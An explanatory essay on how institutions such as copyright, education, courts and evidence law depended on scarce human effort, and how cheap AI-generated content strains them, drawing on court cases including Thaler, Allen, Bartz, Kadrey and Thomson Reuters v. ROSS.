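# Legal institutions that assume scarce human output, and what cheap AI-generated content does to them

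## Which institutions depend on human output being scarce, and how?

Copyright, patents, academic degrees, peer review, court procedure and the law of evidence all developed when writing, inventing, filing and forging took people a lot of time. Their rules depend on this but seldom mention it. A court keeps up with its cases partly because bringing one takes time and trouble, and a jury can trust a voice recording partly because few people have been able to fake one. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, removes most of the time and money that such work used to need. The effects vary by institution because human effort served a different purpose in each.

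### Two falls in cost

A novel is an information good, which means it is costly to make once and cheap to copy. Its production cost is the time and money needed to make the first copy, and its marginal cost is the cost of making one more. If a writer spends 1,000 hours on a novel and values an hour at $30, the production cost is $30,000. The marginal cost of an e-book is close to nothing, so at $5 a copy the writer breaks even after 6,000 sales. A rival who copies the file has no $30,000 to recover and can make money at fifty cents a copy. If nothing stops the rival, the price falls towards marginal cost and the writer never recovers the $30,000. A writer who expects this may not start the novel. Copyright is the usual solution, because it prevents others from selling copies without the writer's permission for a set period.

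Burk (2023), in *Cheap Creativity and What It Will Do*, tells the history of copyright as one long fall in the cost of copying. When scribes copied books by hand, copies were few and dear, and there was hardly anything for copyright to do. The printing press made copies cheaper and the internet brought their cost close to zero. Patents on drugs follow the same logic, since discovering and testing a compound is expensive and manufacturing it is not. (Burk, a law professor, thinks the evidence that these rights really call forth more creation is equivocal at best, and accepts the story mainly to see what AI does to it.)

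AI lowers the cost of producing the first copy. If the writer in the example drafts the novel with AI and spends $300 on software and light editing, the break-even point drops from 6,000 copies to 60. Something like this is already happening. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an author known as "Coral Hart" who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies. Sales of about 250 copies a title would be ruinous for a book that took 1,000 hours but may be decent business for one that took two days. Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest.

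The fall in the cost of copying works and the fall in the cost of producing new ones overlap a little. Home recording and editing software had cut the production cost of a song well before 2022, and AI can also help people imitate existing works. Still, the two affect different institutions, because cheap copying was mostly a problem for people who sold copies, while cheap production of new works matters to anyone who receives documents.

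### Four jobs that cost did

In copyright and patent law, the effort and expense of producing a work justified a reward. A novelist may charge far more than a copy costs because the book took a year to write. In hiring and education, effort worked as a costly signal, an act that reveals a hidden quality because it is harder for those who lack the quality (the economist Michael Spence modeled this formally in 1973). An employer could infer from a carefully tailored application letter that the applicant wanted this job in particular and could write. For journals and courts, effort was a screen that kept out unserious or weak submissions before a person reviewed them. Someone with a flimsy grievance rarely spent three weekends drafting a complaint. In the law of evidence, forgery was rare because it was difficult. Faking a recorded phone call took a gifted mimic or a studio, and most litigants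 had neither.

The reward differs from the other cases because copyright exists to overcome the effort and expense of producing work. Easier production therefore looks like good news, since readers get books that took less effort to make. In the other cases, the effort and expense were useful because they did some sorting for employers, editors and judges for free, mostly without anyone having designed them to. When production becomes easy, these people have to find a substitute or do the sorting themselves.

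Signals and screens also fail in different ways. An application letter works as a signal only if it is harder to write for applicants who can't do the job. AI can make the letter easier for everyone to write without breaking the signal, as long as that difference in effort remains. A screen works even when it requires the same effort from everybody, because the effort deters those who care least. A uniform drop in effort is therefore enough to let them all in.

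Screens of this kind were never very accurate. Having to spend three weekends drafting also stops a tenant who has a good claim but works two jobs and has no lawyer. Some of the people who file because it is now easier were wrongly kept out by the effort it used to take, and they should be excluded from any estimate of the damage.

### Lemley's case against artificial scarcity

The argument that scarcity-based law would run into trouble is older than generative AI. *IP in a World Without Scarcity* (Lemley, 2015) starts from the economic commonplace that things are valuable because they are scarce. Information is not naturally scarce, since one person's reading of a novel leaves just as much of it for the next. Intellectual property (IP) law, which includes copyright and patents, makes it scarce by limiting who may copy it. The internet had already removed scarcity for content, and Lemley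 expected 3D printing, synthetic biology and general-purpose robots to do much the same for physical goods and some services. All of them separate the design of a thing from its manufacture, which leaves the design as the valuable part.

Lemley thinks cheaper creation weakens the case for IP, rather than requiring IP to cover everything so that creators get paid. Lemley (2014), an earlier conference summary of the argument, observes that 50,000 lawsuits and a string of harsher laws had failed to stop online piracy. By the incentive theory, creation should then have collapsed, but it grew, often by several orders of magnitude. If people create largely because they want to, and creating keeps getting cheaper, there is less reason to reward them with exclusive rights. Lemley compares IP to the protection governments once gave airlines, trucking and telephones because nobody could imagine those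 industries surviving competition. He doesn't predict the end of IP, but thinks exclusion should need a justification each time.

The argument about abundance has held up well. By 2024, Lemley's *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* described AI as offering endless new content "for essentially no cost". The argument about motives applies less easily to AI-generated content, because its evidence came from people who made videos, songs and encyclopedia articles for pleasure or for an audience. Someone who puts out 200 romance novels a year under 21 names is probably not doing it for pleasure, and a market full of such books is little evidence of whether other people will keep writing.

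*Copyright and Attention Scarcity*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, raises another objection, this one on behalf of readers. It accepts that information has become abundant and concludes that attention is now scarce. It defends in particular the derivative right, the author's exclusive right to make or license sequels and adaptations. Without that right, it argues, newcomers would rather produce near-copies of popular works than spend time on something distinct, and the redundant works would waste readers' time and distract them. On this view, the effort of avoiding other people's copyrights helps screen out such works.

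The two sides disagree over whether one more similar book helps or burdens the person choosing. In early figures from *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) estimate that readers gained modestly on balance. They found that as AI-assisted releases multiplied, the average book drew fewer ratings and lower scores, but more books found at least a modest readership.

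Either way, the dispute is about the reward that copyright provides. If novels become easy to produce, society may well need less copyright. It does not follow that society can manage with fewer ways of telling which cover letters, legal complaints and recordings to believe when those become easy to produce too.

### Text without the work behind it

In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of a book by Bob Dylan compared photographs online and found that the signatures were identical. Dylan had used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature from a template. The ink was fine, but the buyers had not received copies that Dylan signed by hand. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the episode to introduce "decoupling," which means that people can now produce a text without the human activity that gave the text part of its value.

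The human activity behind a text could contribute three things. It can be evidence, as when an essay shows a teacher what a student knows. It can also form the writer, as when a student learns to build an argument by struggling with one on paper, or a judge who must give written reasons has to think them through. Finally, it can be part of what the text is. A statute is a statute only if a legislature passed it by the right procedure, and the same words from another source would have no legal force. The same is arguably true of an apology, which may be why students at Vanderbilt University were upset in 2023 when a condolence email about a shooting included a note that ChatGPT had helped to write it.

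Only evidence corresponds closely to a job on the earlier list, that of the signal. The work itself also formed the writer and made the text what it is, and an economist who looks only at cost would miss both effects. Their loss is also harder to notice. A teacher notices at once that essays have stopped being informative, and comes to doubt even the essays of students who never used AI. A student who hasn't learned to argue may not find out for years, and the owner of a book signed by a machine may never find out.

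While producing a text required doing the work, nobody had to decide which of these purposes mattered. One teacher could set an essay as a test and another could set the same essay as practice. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use the term "second-order decoupling" for what happens when a shortcut separates purposes that used to be served together. Their example predates chatbots: in 2017, scripts flooded the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, with millions of automated comments on its net-neutrality rules. The agency had never needed to decide whether public comments matter only for their arguments or also as a sign that a citizen cared enough to write. The flood was mainly a sorting problem on the first view, but on the second it destroyed the comments' meaning.

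Reforms face the same difficulty, because a fix for one purpose can leave another unmet. An oral exam can show what a student understands, but the student no longer practises constructing and revising a written argument. A chatbot that teaches by asking questions might restore that practice, but it wouldn't show the examiner what the student can do alone. The PhD is even harder to fix. One recent proposal in mathematics would award the degree mainly for demonstrated expertise, even where AI produced the results. Candidates would still train under a supervisor and face a rigorous defence, but the thesis would no longer be their own discovery, at least in the current sense of "own".

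Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect the need for evidence to prevail in most of these contests, because the teachers, employers, editors and judges who redesign the process notice immediately when evidence is lost. Some employers have moved to interviews and work trials, some colleges are bringing back oral exams, and one newsroom now takes pitches only by phone. They also foresee some institutions giving up. A journal that can't tell how much of a paper AI wrote may decide that the amount never mattered, and a hospital that buys software to write its clinical notes may forget that writing them taught trainee doctors to reason towards a diagnosis.

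This forecast is based on incentives and illustrated with cases, but it doesn't include a count of how often repairs go one way or the other. Not every lost activity is a real loss, either. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour accept that institutions may revise what they want from a text. They use the philosopher Bernard Suits's example that someone who climbs a mountain with ropes is still climbing, but someone who reaches the top by helicopter isn't. Whether using AI is more like using ropes or taking a helicopter probably has to be decided separately for each practice.

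### What stays scarce

The oldest explanation for why institutions may depend on scarce output is that readers have limited attention. Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and that most of the cost of information falls on whoever receives it. Generative AI reduces the sender's work much more than the receiver's. An editor who gets three times as many manuscripts has no more time to read them. AI can also read, but by Simon's test it relieves the people around it only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

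Receivers bear the burden of checking as well as reading. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats verification, meaning checking the origin, truth or quality of something, as the bottleneck. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly with computing power, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The paper argues that this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can judge those in seconds. It also warns that experts learn to check by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs shrinks the supply of future checkers, which adds an economic cost to the loss of formation.

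The gap widens more in some fields than in others. Software can check a formal mathematical proof without a human reader, so verification there gets cheaper along with production. No existing program can check whether a witness is honest or a novel is good. Catalini and colleagues doubt that using AI to check AI will solve this, because similar systems tend to miss the same errors. Burk expects buyers to prize human-made works, as they came to prize handmade goods, flaws included, after the industrial revolution. That also depends on verification, because buyers need to be able to find out which works are human-made.

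Catalini and colleagues expect money to flow to those who will accept liability for what machines produce, much as an insurer does. Law has already dealt with a small version of the question of who answers for a machine's output. In 2011, while abroad, President Obama authorised the use of an autopen to sign legislation. The White House relied on a 2005 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which concluded that a President may delegate the physical act of signing but must personally decide to sign.

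## Why grant copyright in works that cost almost nothing to make?

Long before software could write, economists and lawyers doubted that authors need copyright. The London economist Arnold Plant pointed out in 1934 that English authors had earned money in nineteenth-century America, although American law didn't protect foreign books until 1891. American publishers paid them for early proofs because the first edition to reach the shops took most of the sales. Stephen Breyer, then a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, added in 1970 that a publisher could deter copyists by threatening to undercut them with its own cheap edition. He thought the case for copyright rested on not knowing what would happen without it. He called that case "uneasy" but didn't propose abolishing copyright.

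### The author's sum

William Landes and Richard Posner gave the incentive argument its standard mathematical form in 1989. Write *e* for the production cost of a book, *p* for its price, *c* for its marginal cost and *n* for the number of copies the author sells. An author who writes for money goes ahead if

(*p* − *c*) × *n* ≥ *e*

At a margin of $4 a copy, a book that cost $20,000 to make must sell 5,000 copies to break even, while a book made with AI for $20 must sell only 5.

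Copyright raises an author's earnings by protecting the margin on each copy. Suppose a book has a margin of $4 a copy, and the author would sell 200 copies before copyists drove the price down, or 3,000 copies with an exclusive right. The book then earns $800 without copyright and $12,000 with it. The author would write it either way if it cost $20 to produce, and would not write it even with copyright if it cost $20,000, unless for love or reputation. Copyright changes the decision only for books that cost between $800 and $12,000 to produce.

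So a fall in production cost can make copyright matter more. When AI does some of the research and most of the first draft of a historical novel, cutting its cost from $20,000 to $5,000, the novel enters the range where copyright determines whether it gets written. Works leave that range when their cost falls almost to nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how many works have moved in each direction.

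If a work would exist without copyright, the exclusive right imposes costs without a matching benefit. A reader who would pay $2 for an e-book goes without it at $5, though sending the file costs nothing. Landes and Posner noted that authors borrow from earlier authors, so stronger protection makes later works more expensive to produce. This added expense was minor when a song cost thousands of dollars to make. But if a song costs $20 to make and $200 to check against other people's claims, most of the expense comes from copyright.

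In *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) warn of "copy-mining", in which people generate as many melodies or images as they can in order to hold as many rights as possible. It would be most profitable where courts find infringement on slight resemblance, as in the American "Blurred Lines" case, which concerned the groove and feel of two songs with different melodies, lyrics and chords. They infer this danger from the incentives and give no examples of anyone doing it at scale.

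The Artificial Inventor Project, the campaign behind several test cases on AI authorship, gives one argument for protecting a $20 work on its page *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It is that copyright would encourage firms to develop creative AI and to invest in distributing what it makes. The point about distribution has some force, because copyists can undercut someone who spends $10,000 promoting a $20 song, just as they could undercut someone who spent that much writing one. But a good deal of advertising only moves listeners from one song to another, so the public has less reason to pay for it than for writing. The point about developing AI is weaker. AI companies sell access to their models, and Lemley observes that none of them seemed to be pushing to own the output. OpenAI's terms give any rights in the output to the user.

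E-book releases on Amazon grew while American officials were refusing copyright protection for text that a person had merely prompted. This is weak evidence that such works need no copyright, because the people releasing these books may not know the rule or may expect that nobody will catch them.

### Costs that AI leaves in place

For some works, writing the text was never the main expense. A newspaper may spend $20,000 on an investigation and $200 on writing it up. AI removes most of the $200, but the newspaper still needs almost as much revenue from sales to recover its costs.

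But copyright never covered the $20,000 part. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy the listings in a rival's telephone directory, because copyright protects only what is original to an author and hard work doesn't make a fact original. Anyone may therefore retell the newspaper's findings in other words. This used to take a journalist an afternoon, which gave the newspaper a little accidental protection, but AI can now do it in seconds for any number of websites. The reply is right that reporting stays expensive, but copyright protects only the wording, which AI has made cheap to produce.

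Cooper and colleagues see a similar danger in AI summaries. If readers stop visiting the original source, publishers lose their reason to pay for original work. One remedy they discuss is a payment scheme that sends royalties to authors when authorship can be reliably traced and puts the rest in a common fund, which could support small publishers, for instance. Longer or stronger copyright in the wording would do little to solve this problem.

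A nurse's memoir may describe hard years, but she didn't work those years to earn royalties, so they don't count toward *e*. Only the months she spends turning them into a book count, and AI can shorten those. The old argument for copyright holds up best for works where the effort goes into the expression itself, such as a poem that its author rewrites forty times. Society has another reason to want some of these works because, as Lemley notes, models trained on the output of other models deteriorate. Copyright may well be worth keeping for them, even if they are a shrinking share of what people publish.

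### A rule about who made the work

American judges and officials consider who made a work, not what it cost. Under the human authorship rule, only what a human being created can qualify for copyright. A snapshot taken in a second can earn the same protection as a novel.

The leading case began in November 2018, when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the Creativity Machine, a program he had built, as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused in 2019, a district judge upheld the refusal in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. did the same in March 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* without giving reasons, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026).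 That decision leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not mean the Supreme Court agreed with it.

The appeals judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the widow, widower or children when an author dies, and applicants must state the author's nationality or home. These provisions make no sense for a machine. Thaler replied that corporations have been authors for more than a century, because an employer counts as the author of what its staff create on the job. Those staff are human, and the judges answered that the Act says an employer "is considered" the author, a phrase Congress would not have needed if a company could simply be one.

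Thaler lost on a narrow question, because he had insisted that no person made the picture. Judge Patricia Millett wrote that the author must be a person but could be someone who used AI. She left open how much that person has to do.

Part 2 of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), on copyrightability, concludes that existing law is adequate. A person who uses AI as an aid keeps full protection, and one who edits or arranges AI output can protect the editing and the arrangement. Purely generated material gets no protection, and prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the result, at least with the technology generally available at the time. A tool that carried out a long description exactly would call for a new decision.

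In an earlier decision on a comic book called *Zarya of the Dawn*, the US Copyright Office protected the text but not the individual images, which the author had generated with AI. In another decision, it refused to register an image that an artist had made by giving an AI tool his own photograph and asking for it in the style of Van Gogh, though it agreed that the photograph was protectable. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the Office nor the courts have clearly said how much human contribution is enough for copyright protection.

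### Six hundred prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal court in Colorado, is about where that line falls. In 2022 Jason Allen won a prize at a state fair with "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", an image he had made with the AI generator Midjourney. By his account he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He picked one, asked for variations on it, chose among those, retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it.

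The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to someone who commissions a work. Courts have held that a woman who described her company's needs to programmers was not an author of the program, and that a builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch was not an author of the house plans. Both had supplied ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and someone else had turned the ideas into a particular expression. By contrast, a man who assembled a set of maps and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them could be the author, because the printer only carried out his instructions.

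The dispute is whether Midjourney is more like the draftsman or the printer. The Office says it is more like the draftsman, because Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions, and most of the visual detail depends on its training data and on the random noise from which each picture starts. On this view, Allen's 624 attempts are evidence against him, because a person in control of the picture would not have needed so many.

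That inference seems too quick. A wildlife photographer may take 600 frames to get one good one and still own the photograph. Allen has made the same comparison, according to the list of coverage on Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* page. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had devised the picture by posing Wilde and arranging the scene. Courts have since become more generous, and Lemley complains that they now protect photographs strongly even when almost nothing in them reflects a choice by the photographer. If judges held photographs to the Office's standard for AI, many ordinary snapshots would probably fail. The better argument for the Office is that a photographer at least chooses where to stand and when to press the button, and those choices fix what the picture shows, whereas a prompt leaves most of that open.

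Allen's effort doesn't help him under either argument. The Copyright Office's lawyers say he would not be the author however much work he put into his prompts, which is consistent with *Feist*. The human authorship rule therefore fits the incentive theory only loosely, because it denies protection both to $20 books that don't need it and to an image that took its maker many hours.

The court had all the arguments by the end of February 2026, and the law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) listed the case as pending on 28 May, and there appear to be no later reports of a decision. The Office argues that the judge should defer to its findings of fact and overturn the refusal only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Under that standard, he could uphold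 the refusal as reasonable without saying how much prompting would ever be enough.

### Silence pays

Allen's application named him as the sole author and didn't mention AI. The Copyright Office found out he had used it because the prize had made national news. Its staff offered him a registration covering his own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney made, and he refused. An unknown artist who filled in the form the same way would probably have a registration today.

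The Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies mainly on what applicants tell it. It has registered thousands of works whose makers used AI, so some applicants do disclose it. But protection now depends on how a work was made, which the finished work may not show. Cooper and colleagues point out that a careful artist would have to record every use of an AI tool, only to lose rights by doing so. The duty to disclose also applies to each element of a work. A musician may own a song's lyrics but not its drum track, depending on whether an AI feature in the editing software produced the drums. Cooper imagines an artist who finds an old hard drive full of pictures and can't remember how any of them were made. Such an artist will most likely say that no AI was involved, and AI detectors are not reliable enough to contradict that.

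A judge can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information, and a knowingly false statement on the form can bring a fine of up to $2,500. Suppose that full rights in a picture are worth $1,000 to an artist and the rights left after a disclaimer are worth $100. If an artist who is caught loses only the registration, omitting the disclaimer is more profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 90%. With the maximum fine added, it is still more profitable if that chance is below about one in four. The chance is surely far lower for a picture that never ends up in a lawsuit.

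People who expect to sue behave differently, because their opponents can demand to see how they worked. Law360's 2026 article *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* describes companies that let AI write much of their software. They now document what their engineers contribute, keep people involved in the most valuable projects, and rely more on trade secrecy, which protects confidential code no matter who or what wrote it. The rule therefore has the most effect on companies with lawyers. It may also hurt some people who never used AI. An illustrator who draws everything by hand and throws away the sketches could struggle to rebut an infringer's claim that a machine made the drawings.

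### From the answer to the question

Lemley (2024) considers what happens if courts do protect AI-assisted work on the basis of its prompts. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so anyone may paint a comet over a beach at sunset, and each painter owns only their own version, with its particular colours and composition. That worked well while producing the version was the hard part. Now a person can describe the scene in a prompt and AI can produce the picture in seconds. The expression that copyright exists to reward therefore increasingly comes from AI, and people contribute ideas that copyright leaves free for anyone to use.

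If any human creativity remains to protect, it lies in how the person writes the prompt. A request for a pop song contains no protectable creativity. A request that sets out a mood, a structure and particular lyrics may contain some, and Lemley thinks it reasonable to encourage that creativity. But protection would be thin, because it could cover neither the ideas in the prompt nor the machine's expression of them, only a few details in between.

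The consequences for lawsuits are larger. To prove infringement, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant copied. Defendants seldom admit this, so courts infer it from access to the work and similarity between the two works. Nearly everyone has access to everything online, so similarity decides most cases. If two strangers each ask Midjourney for an impressionist painting of penguins picnicking on a beach, their pictures may look alike even though neither person has seen the other's, because the same model generated both from the same request. The law has always allowed independent creation, but it hardly came up when two people were very unlikely to paint the same picture by chance, and it may come up more now that they can easily write the same short prompt.

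Lemley concludes that access would have to count for more and similarity for less. Prompts are mostly private, so a plaintiff would need a plausible account of how the defendant saw one. A rival could even study a finished image and write fresh prompts until something close came out, arguably without copying anything protected. Only exact copying of the output would remain easy to prove, perhaps with the help of a watermark. (Lemley disclosed that he was defending Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in copyright suits at the time. The argument doesn't obviously favour his client, since it concerns users who sue each other.)

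The argument applies only to works whose own expression came from a machine. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* concerns a freelance artist who accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to make book covers derived from his copyrighted art. In 2026 a New York judge dismissed his claims because he had not shown substantial similarity. The substantial similarity test still works when the plaintiff made the original by hand.

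Lemley expected American practice to drift towards protecting detailed prompts. The 2025 report came out against this, at least for now. He also predicted that if officials keep refusing to protect generated work, copyright will matter less and less to everyday creativity. He would not mind much, given his older doubts about exclusive rights. But he expects companies to lobby for ownership of anything that becomes valuable, and the history of photography gives him some reason to worry, since the narrow right courts recognised in 1884 has grown broad.

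### China and the United Kingdom

In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that Li was the author of an image of a young woman he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li had refined his prompts and adjusted the software's settings, and the judges found enough "intellectual investment" and "personalized expression" in those choices. They ordered Liu, a blogger who had used the image without permission, to pay him 500 yuan, about $70. The US Copyright Office regards much the same activity as repeated guessing, not authorship.

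China does not protect everything people make by prompting, however. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, rejected a claim over Midjourney images of a children's chair because the claimant couldn't produce records showing that she had made creative choices in generating them. Cooper and colleagues judge that an AI-assisted work is more likely to get copyright in China than in the United States, but is not certain to get it in either country. One practical advantage of the Chinese approach is that creators have a reason to keep and disclose records of their AI use, since those records may help them establish copyright instead of costing them the claim.

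Since 1988, British law has provided for copyright in computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. This rule comes closest to pure incentive theory, since it rewards whoever organised the production without requiring them to be creative. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether it works, because a work must also be original, and courts now define originality by an author's own intellectual choices. A work with no human author seems unable to pass that test.

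There is also little sign that the rule has encouraged anyone to create. The British government reviewed it in 2022 and kept it after finding no evidence of harm. In December 2024 it consulted again and said it would remove the rule unless someone showed that it did some good. Repeal would need legislation, and the rule appears to still be in force.

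## Does a flood of AI-made works harm human authors and artists?

Cheap production also affects authors who never use AI, because it lowers their rivals' costs. A gardening writer who must sell 5,000 copies to break even may find dozens of new gardening books, each made for a few dollars, next to hers every month. If her sales drop to 3,000, she loses money and may not write another book. The law generally offers no remedy for losing customers to a cheaper rival. But the company that built the AI may well have copied her book to train it, and copyright regulates copying.

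In the United States, the main issue in most of these disputes is fair use, which lets people copy protected work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

The fourth fair use factor is the effect on the market for the original work, which the Supreme Court has called "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". An author who loses that market loses the incentive that copyright is supposed to provide. The harm is clear when people read the copy instead of the original. Under the more ambitious theory of market dilution, AI-made works harm an author by crowding the market even when they copy nothing from the author.

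### Two rulings in one week

In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled, two days apart, that training a language model on books was fair use, but they disagreed completely about dilution.

Judge William Alsup ruled first, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The authors argued that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Alsup assumed that it would but held that this didn't matter, because the Copyright Act does not exist to protect authors from competition. He compared their complaint to one about "training schoolchildren to write well". He did hold that Anthropic had no fair use defence for keeping a library of pirated books, but those copies replaced sales one for one, which is a different harm from dilution.

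Judge Vince Chhabria ruled next, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025). Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate sites and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria thought the comparison to schoolchildren was a poor one, because no pupil can produce countless competing books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. A reader who buys an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one has replaced one with the other, even if the wording is different. Earlier courts could ignore this kind of harm because a single similar book barely reduces another's sales, but a model can generate millions of them.

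He expected the damage to be uneven. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson might not. AI books would have little effect on Agatha Christie's sales, but they could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

Both judges addressed older cases in which a company copied a rival's software to learn how to make compatible products. Courts allowed that copying even though it produced new competitors, and Alsup cited one of these cases, *Sega v. Accolade*, for his point about competition. Chhabria replied that those companies gained nothing from the creative expression they copied, whereas a language model writes better because it has trained on expression.

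Alsup is surely right that a novelist may learn from other people's novels and then outsell them. But a company training a model, unlike the novelist, has to copy whole books, so it needs a defence. It is then fair to ask about the likely effect on the market.

### What an author would have to prove

Chhabria still ruled for Meta. The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint. They argued instead that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert got it to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. They also claimed the loss of licence fees for training. Chhabria called this circular, because an owner can always say that the disputed use would have earned a fee, and counting that fee would defeat every fair use defence. Alsup also refused to count lost licence fees.

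In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs offered little evidence of dilution beyond an expert's brief mention of AI-made books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales, at least shortly afterwards. *From Input to Impact* (Winters and Mechling, 2025) points out that the bar was low, since Judge Chhabria would have let the claim go forward on any "meaningful evidence" of dilution. He also wrote that training on protected books without permission will be illegal in most cases. The blog post *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) classes that remark as dicta, meaning a comment that the judge did not need to decide the case and that does not bind other courts.

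Chhabria listed the evidence he found lacking, and it would be harder to produce than it looks. A human romance writer who sued Meta over books like those "Coral Hart" reportedly released by the hundred would have to show that Llama can write such books, that they compete with hers in particular, and how many of their buyers would otherwise have bought hers. She would also have to show how much of the loss comes from training on copyrighted books. Suppose she would sell 1,000 copies a year if language models didn't exist, 850 if companies had trained them only on books that are out of copyright, and 800 as things are. Her claim would cover 50 lost sales, not 200. Chhabria suspected that training on copyrighted books would account for many lost sales, because books make models better at long and creative texts, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

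The remedy also does not match the victims. Chhabria notes that a company that loses on fair use will often have to pay for a licence rather than shut its model down. The money would go to authors whose books the company had copied. The next Agatha Christie, who has not published yet, would get nothing unless a later model trained on her work, and she would still have to compete with AI-made books. Dilution may be a decent reason to pay existing authors, but I suspect few newcomers would write more because of such payments.

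### The Copyright Office and its critics

The U.S. Copyright Office had sided with authors on this point six weeks before the rulings. In Part 3 of its report on AI, which covers training and was released in a pre-publication version on 9 May 2025, the Office concluded that some training will be fair use and some will not. It favoured counting dilution under the fourth factor because the law refers to any effect on the market. Slater and Sinnreich (2025) point out in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'* that the Office itself called this "uncharted territory".

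Critics have emphasized that phrase. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argues in the National Law Review's *Universal Music Group May Have Admitted "Dilution" Theory in Copyright Infringement Case* (2026) that neither the statute nor earlier cases support the theory. It quotes the law professor Edward Lee, who objects that dilution would count every output of an AI generator against every work in its training data, whether or not the two are similar. Authors would in effect gain a claim over whole genres.

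Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, warned in a court brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Suppose a scholar copies a thousand detective novels to study their plots, then publishes a manual that helps hundreds of people write their own. Those new novels compete with the originals, and the scholar's copying looks less fair under a loose reading of dilution. Chhabria would presumably answer that no manual has ever produced millions of books. That answer is sensible, but it makes the rule depend on a threshold that no court has set.

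### An appeals court rules on a different kind of AI

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, issued what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with passages from judgments. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

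Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, treated the case as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS used the headnotes for a purpose much like Westlaw's, advertised against Westlaw at similar prices and won over some of its customers. The court held that ROSS's use was not fair use.

The harm in the ROSS case came from one product built to replace another, so the decision does not settle whether thousands of unrelated works can together cause the same harm. ROSS's software also only returned passages from existing judgments, and the court noted that it was not generative AI. Companies that make chatbots can therefore argue that their purpose is further from that of the works they copied than ROSS's was. That argument is weaker if a customer uses a chatbot as a substitute for a particular news site or reference work.

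The trial judge had gone further by counting harm to a potential market for AI training data (Ballard Spahr, 2025), a kind of loss that Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count. Commentators were predictably divided after the appeal. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), called the ruling a disservice to fair use.

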